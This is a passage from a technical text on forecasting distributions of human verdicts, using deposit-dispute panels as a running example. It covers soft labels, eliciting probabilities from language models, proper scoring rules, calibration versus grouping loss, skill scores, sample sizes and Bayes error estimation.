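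With too few recorded verdicts, a flexible model can memorise them and become far too confident about new cases. The method also ignores any order among the verdicts. If PolitiFact rated a claim "true", the penalty is the same whether the model put the rest of its probability on "mostly true" or on "false".

### Graded awards

For a panel that can divide the deposit, a model can output quantiles, such as the amounts that the award has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of not exceeding. It learns them from past awards, one per case, using a penalty that differs for forecasts that are too low and too high, like the landlord's costs for setting money aside. For the 75% quantile, the penalty per unit of error is three times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high.

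In the inventory dispute, the correct values at these three levels are 0, 1,000 and 1,000. From these values we can tell only that the tenant's chance of getting nothing is between 25% and 50%, when it is actually 42%. More levels would narrow the range, but extreme levels are hard to learn because only about one award in a hundred exceeds the 99% quantile. A model that learns each level separately can also predict a 25% quantile higher than the 50% quantile, which is impossible.

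Another option is a mixture of bell curves, where the model outputs the weight, centre and width of each curve. It too can learn from one award per case. Two narrow curves at 0 and 1,000, with weights of 42% and 58%, describe the inventory dispute well. A single normal curve with the right mean and variance fits poorly, because it peaks at 580, a sum the panel never awards, and puts 32% of its probability on awards below 0 or above 1,000. With too many curves, one can become extremely narrow around a single training award, which lowers the penalty without limit but doesn't improve predictions for new cases. Designers usually set a minimum width to prevent this.

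### Asking a language model

A language model that has never seen a panel's verdicts can still produce a distribution. A user can read the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, such as the letters of multiple-choice options. The user can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to write down percentages.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared such methods on survey questions. The target was the share of a group, such as Republicans or the people of one country, that gave each answer. The paper measured error by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For example, a forecast of 70–30 for a true split of 58–42 has an error of 0.12.

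| How GPT-4 expressed the distribution | Average error |
|---|---|
| Percentages in words | 0.229 |
| Next-word probabilities, flattened | 0.273 |
| Thirty sample answers written in one reply | 0.278 |
| Next-word probabilities | 0.550 |
| For comparison: equal chances for every answer | 0.363 |

GPT-4's next-word probabilities did worse than assigning every answer the same probability. Next-word probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two answers, especially in models trained with RLHF. Lacking information about the right distribution cannot fully explain this. In one test, Meister and colleagues stated a coin's bias in the prompt and asked the model to simulate a flip. The next-word probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, although the model could repeat the bias in words or write out thirty flips in roughly the right proportions.

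The flattening in the table divides all the scores by one number before the softmax. It helped GPT-4 a lot, but lowered the error of Llama 3 70B only from 0.495 to 0.469. Choosing the number well requires some cases where the human answers are known.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly has the same fault, since every reply comes from the same concentrated distribution. Counting replies also adds noise. If the model's probability for "upheld" were 58%, the share of "upheld" among forty replies would typically differ from that by about 8 percentage points.

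Percentages stated in words were the most accurate form for every model in the comparison, but they can be spread too evenly across the possible answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested three open models on the World Values Survey. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the models' stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for their next-word probabilities. One model's stated percentages matched only one of 66 countries and regions better than Mongolia, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. The close match was accidental, because Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly too.

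The answer with the highest stated percentage also differed from the model's most likely next word on 37% of questions. Liu and colleagues therefore blend the stated percentages with the next-word probabilities, so that the top answer usually matches the one the model would give. Across six models, the blend raised that agreement from 72% to 96%, but increased the error against the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The larger error may be acceptable for studying the model's own behaviour, but there is no reason to accept it when predicting slow judgments, because the target is what people decide.

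### Soft labels and single verdicts

If several judges have decided the same case, the training label can be the share of judges who gave each answer, known as a soft label. Slow verdicts take a long time to collect, so most projects will have only one per case. In principle, the model learns the same thing from single verdicts as from soft labels.

Write *p*<sub>*k*</sub> for the true chance of verdict *k* given the input, and suppose the recorded verdict *V* is a random draw with those chances. The expected training penalty is then

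E[−log *q*<sub>*V*</sub>] = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub> log *q*<sub>*k*</sub>

The right-hand side is the penalty for a soft label equal to *p*. It equals the entropy of *p*, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub> log(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>/*q*<sub>*k*</sub>), which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. So the best forecast is *q* = *p* for both kinds of label. For the deposit complaint, the penalty −0.58 log *q* − 0.42 log(1 − *q*) is lowest at *q* = 0.58.

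The argument depends on each verdict being a fair draw. Rulings that a scheme publishes because they are instructive are not fair draws, and neither are majority votes. In the dispute about the stain, panels with the complete file uphold 58% of complaints, so the majority verdict of a very large number of panels would nearly always be "upheld". A model trained on those majorities would forecast close to 100%.

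*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the same equivalence and tests it on CIFAR-10H, the relabelled version of the CIFAR-10 pictures. With all the votes available, the average penalty on new pictures was 0.510 for soft labels, 0.505 for one random vote per picture, redrawn at the start of each pass through the data, and 0.728 for majority labels. The difference between soft labels and random draws was not significant. With only five votes per picture, random draws did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586).

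That result is less encouraging for slow judgments than it looks, because the model kept seeing new draws for the same picture. When the researchers kept each draw for 50 passes before replacing it, the penalty rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A project with one verdict per case has no new draws to use, so it has to rely on many similar cases.

Most studies in this field compare soft labels with majority votes, so they show what is lost by discarding minority votes. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' distribution without significantly reducing accuracy. The divergence between predictions and annotators fell by 32% for ambiguous pictures, 16% for politeness ratings and 13% for logical inference. The paper gives 32% as the average, but these three figures average 20%.

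Some of the benefit of soft labels in earlier studies may have come from correcting wrong labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people relabel images of digits, about six per image. The most common answer differed from the original label for about 3% of handwritten digits and about 33% of ambiguous digits that a model had generated and labelled. To remove the effect of these corrections, they compared soft labels with majority labels from the same new annotations. Soft labels still improved accuracy somewhat, but their main benefits were better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results between training runs. Models trained on the machine-made soft labels did not reproduce human uncertainty, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing scarce human verdicts with a model's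 guesses.

Missing evidence changes what a soft label measures. Ten panels that read the same deposit file will mostly agree, so the share ruling for one side will be near 90% or 10%. The 58% figure is the share across many disputes with the same complaint.

This affects how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose a project can pay for 1,000 panel verdicts on disputes with this complaint. With *n* disputes and *m* panels per dispute, the variance of the estimated chance of "upheld" is

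(0.1536 + 0.09/*m*) / *n*

where 0.1536 is the variance due to the inventory and 0.09 is the variance due to judge disagreement. One panel for each of 1,000 disputes gives a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. Ten panels for each of 100 disputes gives 4.0 points, because the project has then learned about only 100 inventories. Repeated verdicts are still useful for measuring judge disagreement itself.

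Asking each judge for probabilities instead of one answer, as *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) does with image annotators, is a cheaper way to get more information. But a deposit panel that has read the file would give a probability near 90% or 10%, so this too reduces only the noise from disagreement.

### One forecast for each possible fact

A predictor can also name the facts that might decide the case, give the verdict distribution under each possibility, and state how likely each possibility is. For the deposit complaint, such a conditional report has three lines:

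- There is probably no signed inventory (60%), in which case the panel upholds the complaint with a probability of 90%.
- If there is one (40%), the panel upholds the complaint with a probability of 10%.
- Overall, the chance is 58%.

The landlord presumably knows whether an inventory exists, and can use 10% if it does or 90% if it doesn't. A letting agent whose records show that 85% of such tenancies have one can weight the two figures accordingly and get 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 22%. Neither could work out these estimates from the 58% alone.

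A conditional report is also easier to correct. The writing assistant described earlier changed how often a silent complaint came from a tenancy without an inventory, but it didn't change how panels ruled once they had the file. The forecast can therefore be corrected by counting inventories again, without collecting new verdicts.

Complaints and verdicts alone are not enough to train such a predictor. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* that pairs of inputs and outcomes determine the overall distribution but not how it divides according to a hidden fact. A 58% rate could come from a hidden fact that settles every case, or from no hidden fact at all. Past rulings that record whether there was an inventory would supply the missing information. One model could then learn how often complaints like this one come from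 tenancies without an inventory, and another could learn to predict the verdict from the complaint and whether there was an inventory.

When no such records exist, a language model can generate possible versions of the missing facts. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarifications of an input, adds each one to the input separately, and combines the resulting predictions. Vashurin and colleagues built on this idea and tested it by cutting the key passage from each of 1,000 texts. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five possible clarifications for each text, both with and without the passage, and smaller models answered a question using each clarified version.

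They then measured how much the answers varied between the five versions. A random damaged text scored higher on this measure than a random intact one 77% to 79% of the time. The models' ordinary uncertainty, without clarifications, scored 73% to 78%, so imagining the missing facts helped only a little. It helped more with questions that have several possible meanings, where it scored 60% to 67% and ordinary uncertainty was no better than chance. The questions had reference answers, so the experiment does not show how well the method would forecast human verdicts.

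Imagined facts are risky because their weights depend on how often the model imagines them. If a language model imagines a signed inventory in four out of five versions of the deposit dispute, the combined forecast is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, which can be wrong even if both conditional forecasts are perfect. The list of imagined facts may also omit the deciding one, and the number of combinations grows quickly, with three yes-or-no facts making eight. A practical report would probably name the one or two facts that change the forecast most and average over the others.

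### How closely language models match people

Most tests of predicted distributions give people and models the same complete input. The spread in the human answers then comes from disagreement, and the tests do not show whether a model accounts for evidence missing from its input.

Many of them also have few annotators per item, which makes even good forecasts look bad. If the true split is 58–42 and five people vote, a perfect forecast would miss their split by 17 percentage points on average. With 100 people, it would miss by about 4 points. This noise is much smaller for items on which nearly everyone agrees.

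*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Learning with Disagreements shared task, in which 15 teams predicted how annotators would divide. One of its four datasets contains 18,778 short social media exchanges, with about five annotators each. The best system's forecast of the share of annotators who would call a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent split in the training data. Another dataset asks for sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6. To match the annotators' distributions, the best forecasts would need their probability moved by an average of 0.75 steps on that scale, compared with 1.17 for the baseline. The other two datasets, on paraphrases and logical inference, have only 500 items each. In all four datasets, the annotators disagreed about a complete input.

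The three leading systems predicted each annotator's answer separately and then counted the answers. One of them, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), showed a language model ten of an annotator's earlier labels before asking it to predict the next one. The same approach could estimate a deposit panel's leniency from its earlier rulings, but would not work for a new panel. The competition did not have this problem because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

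Predictions can match the overall distribution without being accurate for each person, because shuffling them among the people would leave that distribution unchanged. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with language models that imitated particular people, using detailed information about each person. The imitations could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which people differed from the average.

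Emotion labels are harder to predict for a model without special training. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had labelled with 28 categories, and asked four language models for 40 answers per comment. The distance between the models' distributions and the human ones ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A much smaller model trained on this kind of data scored 0.30. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the annotators' disagreement, at 0.47 compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the four larger models.

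Using some human labels to correct the language models' outputs afterwards reduced the distance by 12% to 14% for three of the four models and increased it for the fourth. Part of the remaining distance must be noise from having so few annotators. The annotators and the models read the same comment, so this too tests only how well the models predict disagreement.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that the split among 32 different models' answers estimated the split in human answers as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task. Each model gave one answer to each of 1,000 items in each of three reasoning tasks. Every item had 100 human labels, so sampling noise was small.

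The number is low because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise it only to between 2.4 and 4.0. On a separate set of online comments rated by people for toxicity, 32 models were worth about 1.5 people. Each model gave a single answer, so the study does not show how well a panel could do if its members reported probabilities. People and models again had the same input.

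*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the problem of missing evidence. Five people read a caption and a statement, and judged whether the caption implied the statement, contradicted it or left it open. The same five later judged the statement against the photograph that the caption described. The 225 captions had originally left the statement open, and the researchers chose them so that the photographs would confirm, refute and leave open about equal numbers of statements.

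Thirteen models judged both versions. Their average total variation distance from the human answers ranged from 0.19 to 0.34 for captions and from 0.39 to 0.56 for photographs. The models had the same evidence as the people in both conditions, so these figures do not measure how well a model with only the caption would predict a verdict based on the photograph.

The human answers indicate how hard that would be. The distance between the five people's answers to the caption and their answers to the photograph averaged 0.48. When shown the photograph, 12 of the 13 models came closer to the people's photograph verdicts than the people's own caption verdicts did. Seeing the photograph did not clearly reduce disagreement among the five people, which fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85. In 27 pairs, all five agreed on one answer to the caption and then on a different one to the photograph, so the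 change could not have been predicted from their agreement on the caption.

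## Scoring a predicted distribution against one verdict

A panel rules on each deposit dispute only once, and a single ruling cannot show whether 58% was a good forecast. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the problem with rain. The chance of rain might be 50% every day, or it might be 100% on some days and 0% on the rest because the wet days had been chosen at random before time began. The weather records would look the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine the probability for any single day.

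We can still use records to tell whether one forecaster is better than another. If someone predicted new days more accurately than a constant forecast of 50%, we would have to reject the constant forecast. The usual method is to score each forecast against its one verdict and average the scores over many cases.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule sets a penalty for each combination of forecast and verdict. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), in 1950 Glenn Brier made the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

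Penalizing a forecast by its distance from the verdict discourages honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes 58% has an expected penalty of 0.49 for reporting 58%, but only 0.42 for reporting 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses an equivalent rule, the linear score, which encourages forecasters to exaggerate whatever they think most likely.

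The Brier score squares the distance. For a forecast *q* and a verdict *V* it is (*q* − *V*)². By the earlier proof for squared error, if the true chance of "upheld" is *p*, the expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score, which is the training penalty described earlier, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual verdict. Its expected value is lowest only when the forecaster gives the true probabilities, so it too is strictly proper. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is bits. The table gives both scores for the deposit complaint, where the true chance is 58%.

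| Forecast | Brier if upheld | Brier if rejected | Brier, expected | Log if upheld | Log if rejected | Log, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.176 | 0.336 | 0.244 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.258 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 1.03 |
| 99% | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.412 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.80 |

The 70% forecast scores better than the 58% forecast whenever the panel upholds the complaint, which is most of the time, but it scores worse on average. The best expected scores are 0.244, the variance of the verdict, and 0.98, its entropy.

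Proper scores share the same best forecast but can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Suppose the complaint states that no inventory exists, so the true chance is 90%. A forecast of 99% raises the expected Brier score by 0.008 and a forecast of 78% raises it by 0.014, so 99% is better by the Brier score. The expected log score rises by 0.21 bits for 99% and 0.07 bits for 78%, so 78% is better by the log score.

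Gneiting and Raftery connect this difference to the decisions based on forecasts. Someone who acts only above a threshold probability, like the tenant's adviser at 75%, cares about errors that cross it. The Brier score in effect weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that even unlimited data would not make the rankings agree, so the choice of score should depend on the use.

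For graded verdicts, such as awards of any sum up to 1,000, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write *F*(*t*) for the forecast probability that the award is at most *t*, and *y* for the actual award. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − **1**[*y* ≤ *t*])² d*t*

where **1**[*y* ≤ *t*] is 1 if the award is at most *t* and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "is the award at most *t*?", added up over every *t*. In the inventory dispute, the correct forecast puts 42% on 0 and 58% on 1,000, so *F*(*t*) is 0.42 everywhere in between. If the panel awards 1,000, the score is 0.42² × 1,000 = 176. If it awards nothing, the score is 0.58² × 1,000 = 336. The average is 244.

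The CRPS of a forecast that names a single sum is its absolute error. A forecaster who answers "580" therefore scores 420 or 580, depending on the verdict, for an average of 487. That is twice the average penalty of the two-peaked forecast, although both forecasts have the same mean.

The CRPS also gives credit for near misses. Suppose the award is 900. A forecast split equally between 800 and 1,000 scores 50, and one split equally between 0 and 200 scores 750. The log score is infinite for both, because neither assigned any probability to 900. The CRPS can also use a sample of possible awards directly, which suits forecasts that come from asking a language model the same question many times.

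Real awards are often exactly 0 or 1,000, so the very narrow curves described earlier can lower the log score without limit on new cases too. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition and that scores based on *F* avoid it.

### Calibration error, grouping loss and the unavoidable part

An average Brier score of 0.15 could come from an excellent predictor of uncertain verdicts or a poor predictor of nearly certain ones, as Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, divide the expected value of any proper score into parts that help tell these apart. Write *q* for the forecast, *c* for the share of complaints upheld among all those that receive that forecast, and *p* for the true chance given the full input. For the Brier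 score,

E[(*q* − *V*)²] = E[(*q* − *c*)²] + E[(*c* − *p*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

The parts add up exactly because *p* averages to *c* among cases with the same forecast, so the cross terms vanish. The first part is the calibration error. The second is the grouping loss, which arises when a predictor gives the same forecast to cases that its input would allow it to distinguish. The third is the unavoidable part. (Kull and Flach add up the squared errors for both verdicts, so their Brier scores are twice as large as those here.)

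The 1,000 deposit disputes described earlier illustrate all of this. The chance of success is 58% for the 400 complaints that do not mention an inventory, 10% for the 540 that mention a signed one, and 90% for the 60 that state that none exists. Suppose a crude predictor checks only whether the word "inventory" appears, and forecasts 70% if it is absent and 18% if it is present.

| Part of the Brier score | Calculation | Size |
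|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.58)² | 0.006 |
| Grouping loss | 0.54 × (0.18 − 0.10)² + 0.06 × (0.18 − 0.90)² | 0.035 |
| Unavoidable part | 0.4 × 0.2436 + 0.6 × 0.09 | 0.151 |
| Total | | 0.192 |

The 18% forecast is perfectly calibrated, because panels uphold 108 of the 600 complaints that contain the word, but it is wrong for each individual complaint. A predictor that used the whole sentence would remove the grouping loss. No predictor that uses only the complaint could reduce the unavoidable loss of 0.151, of which 0.061 comes from the missing inventory and 0.09 from judge disagreement.

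Some of the calibration error can be removed without verdicts on individual cases, using only the overall rate at which panels uphold complaints, which a deposit scheme might publish in its annual report. The crude predictor's forecasts average 38.8%, but panels uphold 34% of all complaints. Kull and Flach prove that shifting every forecast by the difference always lowers the Brier score. Here, lowering each forecast by 4.8 percentage points removes 0.002 of the 0.006 calibration error.

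Grouping loss is harder to measure, since nobody observes *p*. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it. They take cases with the same forecast, divide them by input features, and compare the outcomes. If cases with a forecast of 70% fall into two equal groups with rates of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss among them is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It could be larger, because *p* may also vary within each group. The team found grouping loss in widely used image and language models, notably on data unlike the training data.

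The method can find only differences that are visible in the input. Splitting the 400 silent complaints by length or tone would reveal nothing about the inventory if neither is related to it.

### Two coins

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use coins to show how little calibration can guarantee. Suppose half of all tosses use a red coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the other half use a blue coin that lands heads 10% of the time. A forecaster who always says "50% heads" is perfectly calibrated, because half of all tosses land heads. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a fair coin. A forecaster who looks at the colour and says 90% for red and 10% for blue is also calibrated, but scores 0.09.

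The difference of 0.16 is grouping loss if both forecasters can see the colour. If the colour is not part of the input, 50% is the best possible forecast and the same 0.16 is unavoidable, even though the coins and the scores are identical. Johnson and colleagues propose that a model also report how much the true probabilities vary among the cases it cannot tell apart, which they call second-order calibration.

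Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show the same gap on a larger scale in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and forecast whether each answer was correct. Forecasting 50% every time gave a calibration error of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasts based on each question's difficulty had a calibration error of 0.01 and a better Brier score, 0.17.

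### When judges disagree

Accuracy, the share of correct guesses, cannot distinguish a forecast of 51% from one of 99%, because both amount to guessing "upheld".

Expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, can give a bad score to a predictor that correctly reports how people disagree. It groups predictions by the probability of the top answer, compares that probability with how often the top answer was right, and averages the gaps. "Right" usually means matching the majority of annotators. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) applied the measure to an imaginary perfect predictor, which reported the exact share of 100 people who gave each answer to questions about whether one sentence implies another. This predictor matched the majority every time, but its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a real language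 model.

In the dispute over the stain, for example, the majority verdict across many panels would nearly always be "upheld". A correct forecast of 58% would therefore look far too low, and only a false forecast near 100% would count as calibrated.

The majority label causes this problem, not calibration itself. If each case has a verdict from one randomly chosen panel, forecasts of 58% come true 58% of the time. Slow judgments usually come one per case, so they don't have this problem unless a project collects several verdicts and merges them.

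Lowering calibration error, the usual measure, can leave forecasts nearly as bad as before. Baan and colleagues flattened the real model's probabilities, which cut its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the human answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Both very poor and nearly perfect forecasts became rarer. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. On similar questions, a model trained on majority labels had a calibration error of 0.036, against 0.098 for one trained on the full split of 100 annotators. But the second model was closer to the human split, with a squared distance of 0.079 against 0.118.

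When many people have judged the same case, it makes sense to report the distance between the forecast and their answers. The choice of distance matters when there are few judges. For a yes-or-no verdict, total variation distance is the same as absolute error, so it has the flaw of the linear score. Suppose 90% of people would call a reply ironic, and five of them label it. All five will say "ironic" 59% of the time, so a forecaster minimises the expected total variation distance by reporting 100%. Expected squared distance is lowest at a forecast of 90%, however many people label the reply. Baan and colleagues call total variation distance a proper scoring rule, but that holds only if the human distribution is known almost exactly, as it nearly is with 100 votes. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition used a multiple of total variation distance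 for its irony data, which had about five annotators per item.

The number of judges needed also depends on the purpose. Kohli trained models on labels from 3 to 100 annotators per item. About 10 annotators per item gave most of the improvement in matching the human distribution, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50.

Even a suitable distance is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), GPT-5's labels had a total variation distance of 0.57 from the human labels, where 1 means no overlap. That is closer to the 0.45 between two sets of human labels than to the 0.75 for a randomised baseline.

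### Skill relative to the base rate and the floor

When each case has only one verdict, a skill score provides the comparison. It measures how far a predictor has moved from a simple baseline towards an ideal:

skill = (*B*<sub>base</sub> − *B*) / (*B*<sub>base</sub> − *B*<sub>ideal</sub>)

*B* is the predictor's average Brier score, and *B*<sub>base</sub> is the score from predicting the overall rate for every case. Meteorologists usually set *B*<sub>ideal</sub> to zero, the score for foreseeing every outcome. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the best score achievable from the available information, and calls the result completeness. The paper notes that 55% accuracy would be remarkable for predicting stock movements from past returns but very poor for predicting the Earth's movement from the positions of the sun and planets.

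| Forecaster for the 1,000 disputes | Brier score | Skill, ideal = 0 | Skill, ideal = floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% for every complaint | 0.224 | 0% | 0% |
| Crude word check | 0.192 | 15% | 45% |
| Best use of the complaint | 0.151 | 33% | 100% |

The 100% means that more training would not improve the best predictor, and that further progress requires more evidence. The 33% alone might suggest that the predictor needed more training. Fudenberg and colleagues draw the same lesson from economics. A leading model of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, so improving its predictions much further would require new kinds of data. The best model they tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete, so a better theory could improve on it substantially.

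Skill relative to the floor is only as accurate as the estimate of the floor, and estimating the floor usually requires repeated verdicts or many near-identical cases. If the floor for the 1,000 disputes were estimated at 0.18 instead of 0.151, the crude predictor's skill would appear to be 74%. The raw score and the base-rate score should therefore always be reported with the skill.

Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The baseline usually comes from the same verdicts as the score, which gives forecasters a slight incentive to report probabilities that differ from what they believe. The incentive becomes negligible with many cases, and fixing the baseline and the floor in advance removes it.

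Comparing raw scores from different datasets is a more serious mistake. A perfect predictor scores 0.244 on the silent complaints. On complaints stating that no inventory exists, a predictor that gives 60% when the true probability is 90% scores 0.09 + 0.3² = 0.18. The worse predictor gets the better, lower score because its cases are easier. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about weather forecasts for different places and seasons, and consider scores directly comparable only on exactly the same cases.

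With the log score, a single confident miss can decide a comparison. A forecaster who gives one chance in a million to a verdict that then occurs receives a penalty of about 20 bits. That adds 0.2 bits to the average over 100 cases, four times the expected difference between forecasting 58% and 70% for the deposit complaint. If the forecast for that verdict was zero, the average becomes infinite. A predictor that queries a language model forty times and gets "upheld" every time can easily make such a forecast. Adding one imaginary reply for each verdict turns 40 out of 40 into 41 out of 42, or 98%, and limits the penalty to 5.4 bits. The log score's heavy penalty may still be useful where false certainty is dangerous.

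### How many verdicts are enough

Suppose one predictor gives 58% for the deposit complaint and another gives 65%. With *n* independent verdicts on such complaints, the typical error in the observed rate is √(0.2436/*n*). For 100 verdicts, that is about 5 percentage points, not much smaller than the 7-point gap between the forecasts.

A standard calculation asks for two safeguards. If 58% is correct, the test should wrongly reject it only 5% of the time, and if the rival figure is correct, the test should reject 58% at least 80% of the time. For a rival figure *r*, the number of verdicts needed is roughly

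*n* = (1.96 √(0.58 × 0.42) + 0.84 √(*r*(1 − *r*)))² / (*r* − 0.58)²

| Rival forecast | Verdicts needed to tell it from 58% |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 4,800 |
| 65% | about 380 |
| 70% | about 130 |
| 90% | about 15 |

At Ought's estimate of five hours per slow judgment, 380 verdicts would take nearly a year of full-time work.

Showing that one predictor has a better Brier score takes more data. If the true rate is 58%, the predictor that outputs 58% has an expected advantage of 0.07² = 0.0049 per case, but the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.069. Detecting the advantage with the same safeguards takes about 1,560 verdicts, or four years of work. This is four times as many verdicts because the two predictors score equally well at an observed rate of 61.5%, half as far from 58% as 65% is. After 100 verdicts, the worse predictor would be ahead about 24% of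 the time.

Small samples also make good predictors look badly calibrated. If 20 complaints receive a correct forecast of 58%, the share that panels uphold will differ from 58% by about 9 percentage points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have a measured calibration error near 0.09 if the error were calculated from many such groups.

Two predictors will agree on many cases, and those cases are little help in deciding which is better. Roth and colleagues therefore gather the cases where one predictor's forecast is well above the other's. The average verdict in that group must be far from at least one predictor's average forecast, and correcting that predictor's forecasts for the group lowers its squared error. Repeating this brings the two predictors into agreement on nearly all cases, and the number of verdicts required does not depend on how complex the predictors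 are. The forecasts can still be wrong after they agree, because both predictors can share a mistake.

All these numbers are calculated as if the verdicts were independent. Fifty disputes with the same landlord may all depend on whether that landlord keeps signed inventories. If so, they provide little more information about the missing fact than one dispute would.

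## Measuring the error that no predictor could avoid

To compare a predictor with the best achievable score, we need an estimate of that score. We can calculate the Bayes error in the deposit dispute because we chose the probabilities ourselves. For real cases, we have to estimate it from verdicts, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

### Averaging the minority share

The most direct method comes from Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* Collect several verdicts on each case, find the share of judges in the minority, and average these shares over all the cases. If *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of "upheld" in case *i*, the estimate for *n* cases is

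(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, 1 − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>)

This estimate applies the definition of Bayes error to a sample. It needs neither a trained model nor the cases themselves, so a hospital could contribute its doctors' decisions and confidence without releasing patient records. If the chances are exact, the estimate is correct on average. With 1,000 cases, it falls within about 2 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

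In practice, each chance is estimated as a share of a few verdicts. If a case has only one verdict, there is no minority, so the estimated error is zero however uncertain the case is. The table shows the average estimate for two kinds of deposit dispute when every panel reads the complete file. Panels go against the usual ruling 10% of the time in the inventory dispute and 42% of the time in the stain dispute.

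| Verdicts per dispute | Inventory dispute (true value 0.10) | Stain dispute (true value 0.42) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.303 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.411 |

Ushio and colleagues proved that the estimate is never too high on average. In each case, the truly less likely verdict has a share of the votes that on average equals its true chance. The minority share is never larger than that share, and it is smaller whenever the less likely verdict wins the vote, so on average it is at most the true chance.

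They also limited the size of the shortfall. With *m* verdicts on a case where the true chance of "upheld" is *p*, the average shortfall is at most the smaller of

*p*(1 − *p*) / (*m* |2*p* − 1|) and √(π / (2*m*))

For the inventory dispute, the limit is 0.1125/*m*, or about 0.02 with five verdicts. At 58%, it is 1.52/*m* for large *m*, and as cases approach an even split, the slower square-root limit applies. Close cases therefore need many more verdicts than clear ones. At Ought's estimate of five hours per verdict, collecting five verdicts on each of 100 disputes would take 2,500 hours.

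To bound the bias in a Bayes error estimate for a whole dataset, Ushio and colleagues need only an upper limit on the Bayes error, which any real model's error rate provides. Their example is the CIFAR-10 test set, 10,000 pictures with about 50 labels each, sorted into animals and everything else. Their new bound limits the bias to 0.00276. The earlier bound was 0.557, which guaranteed nothing because the Bayes error for a yes-or-no question is never above 0.5.

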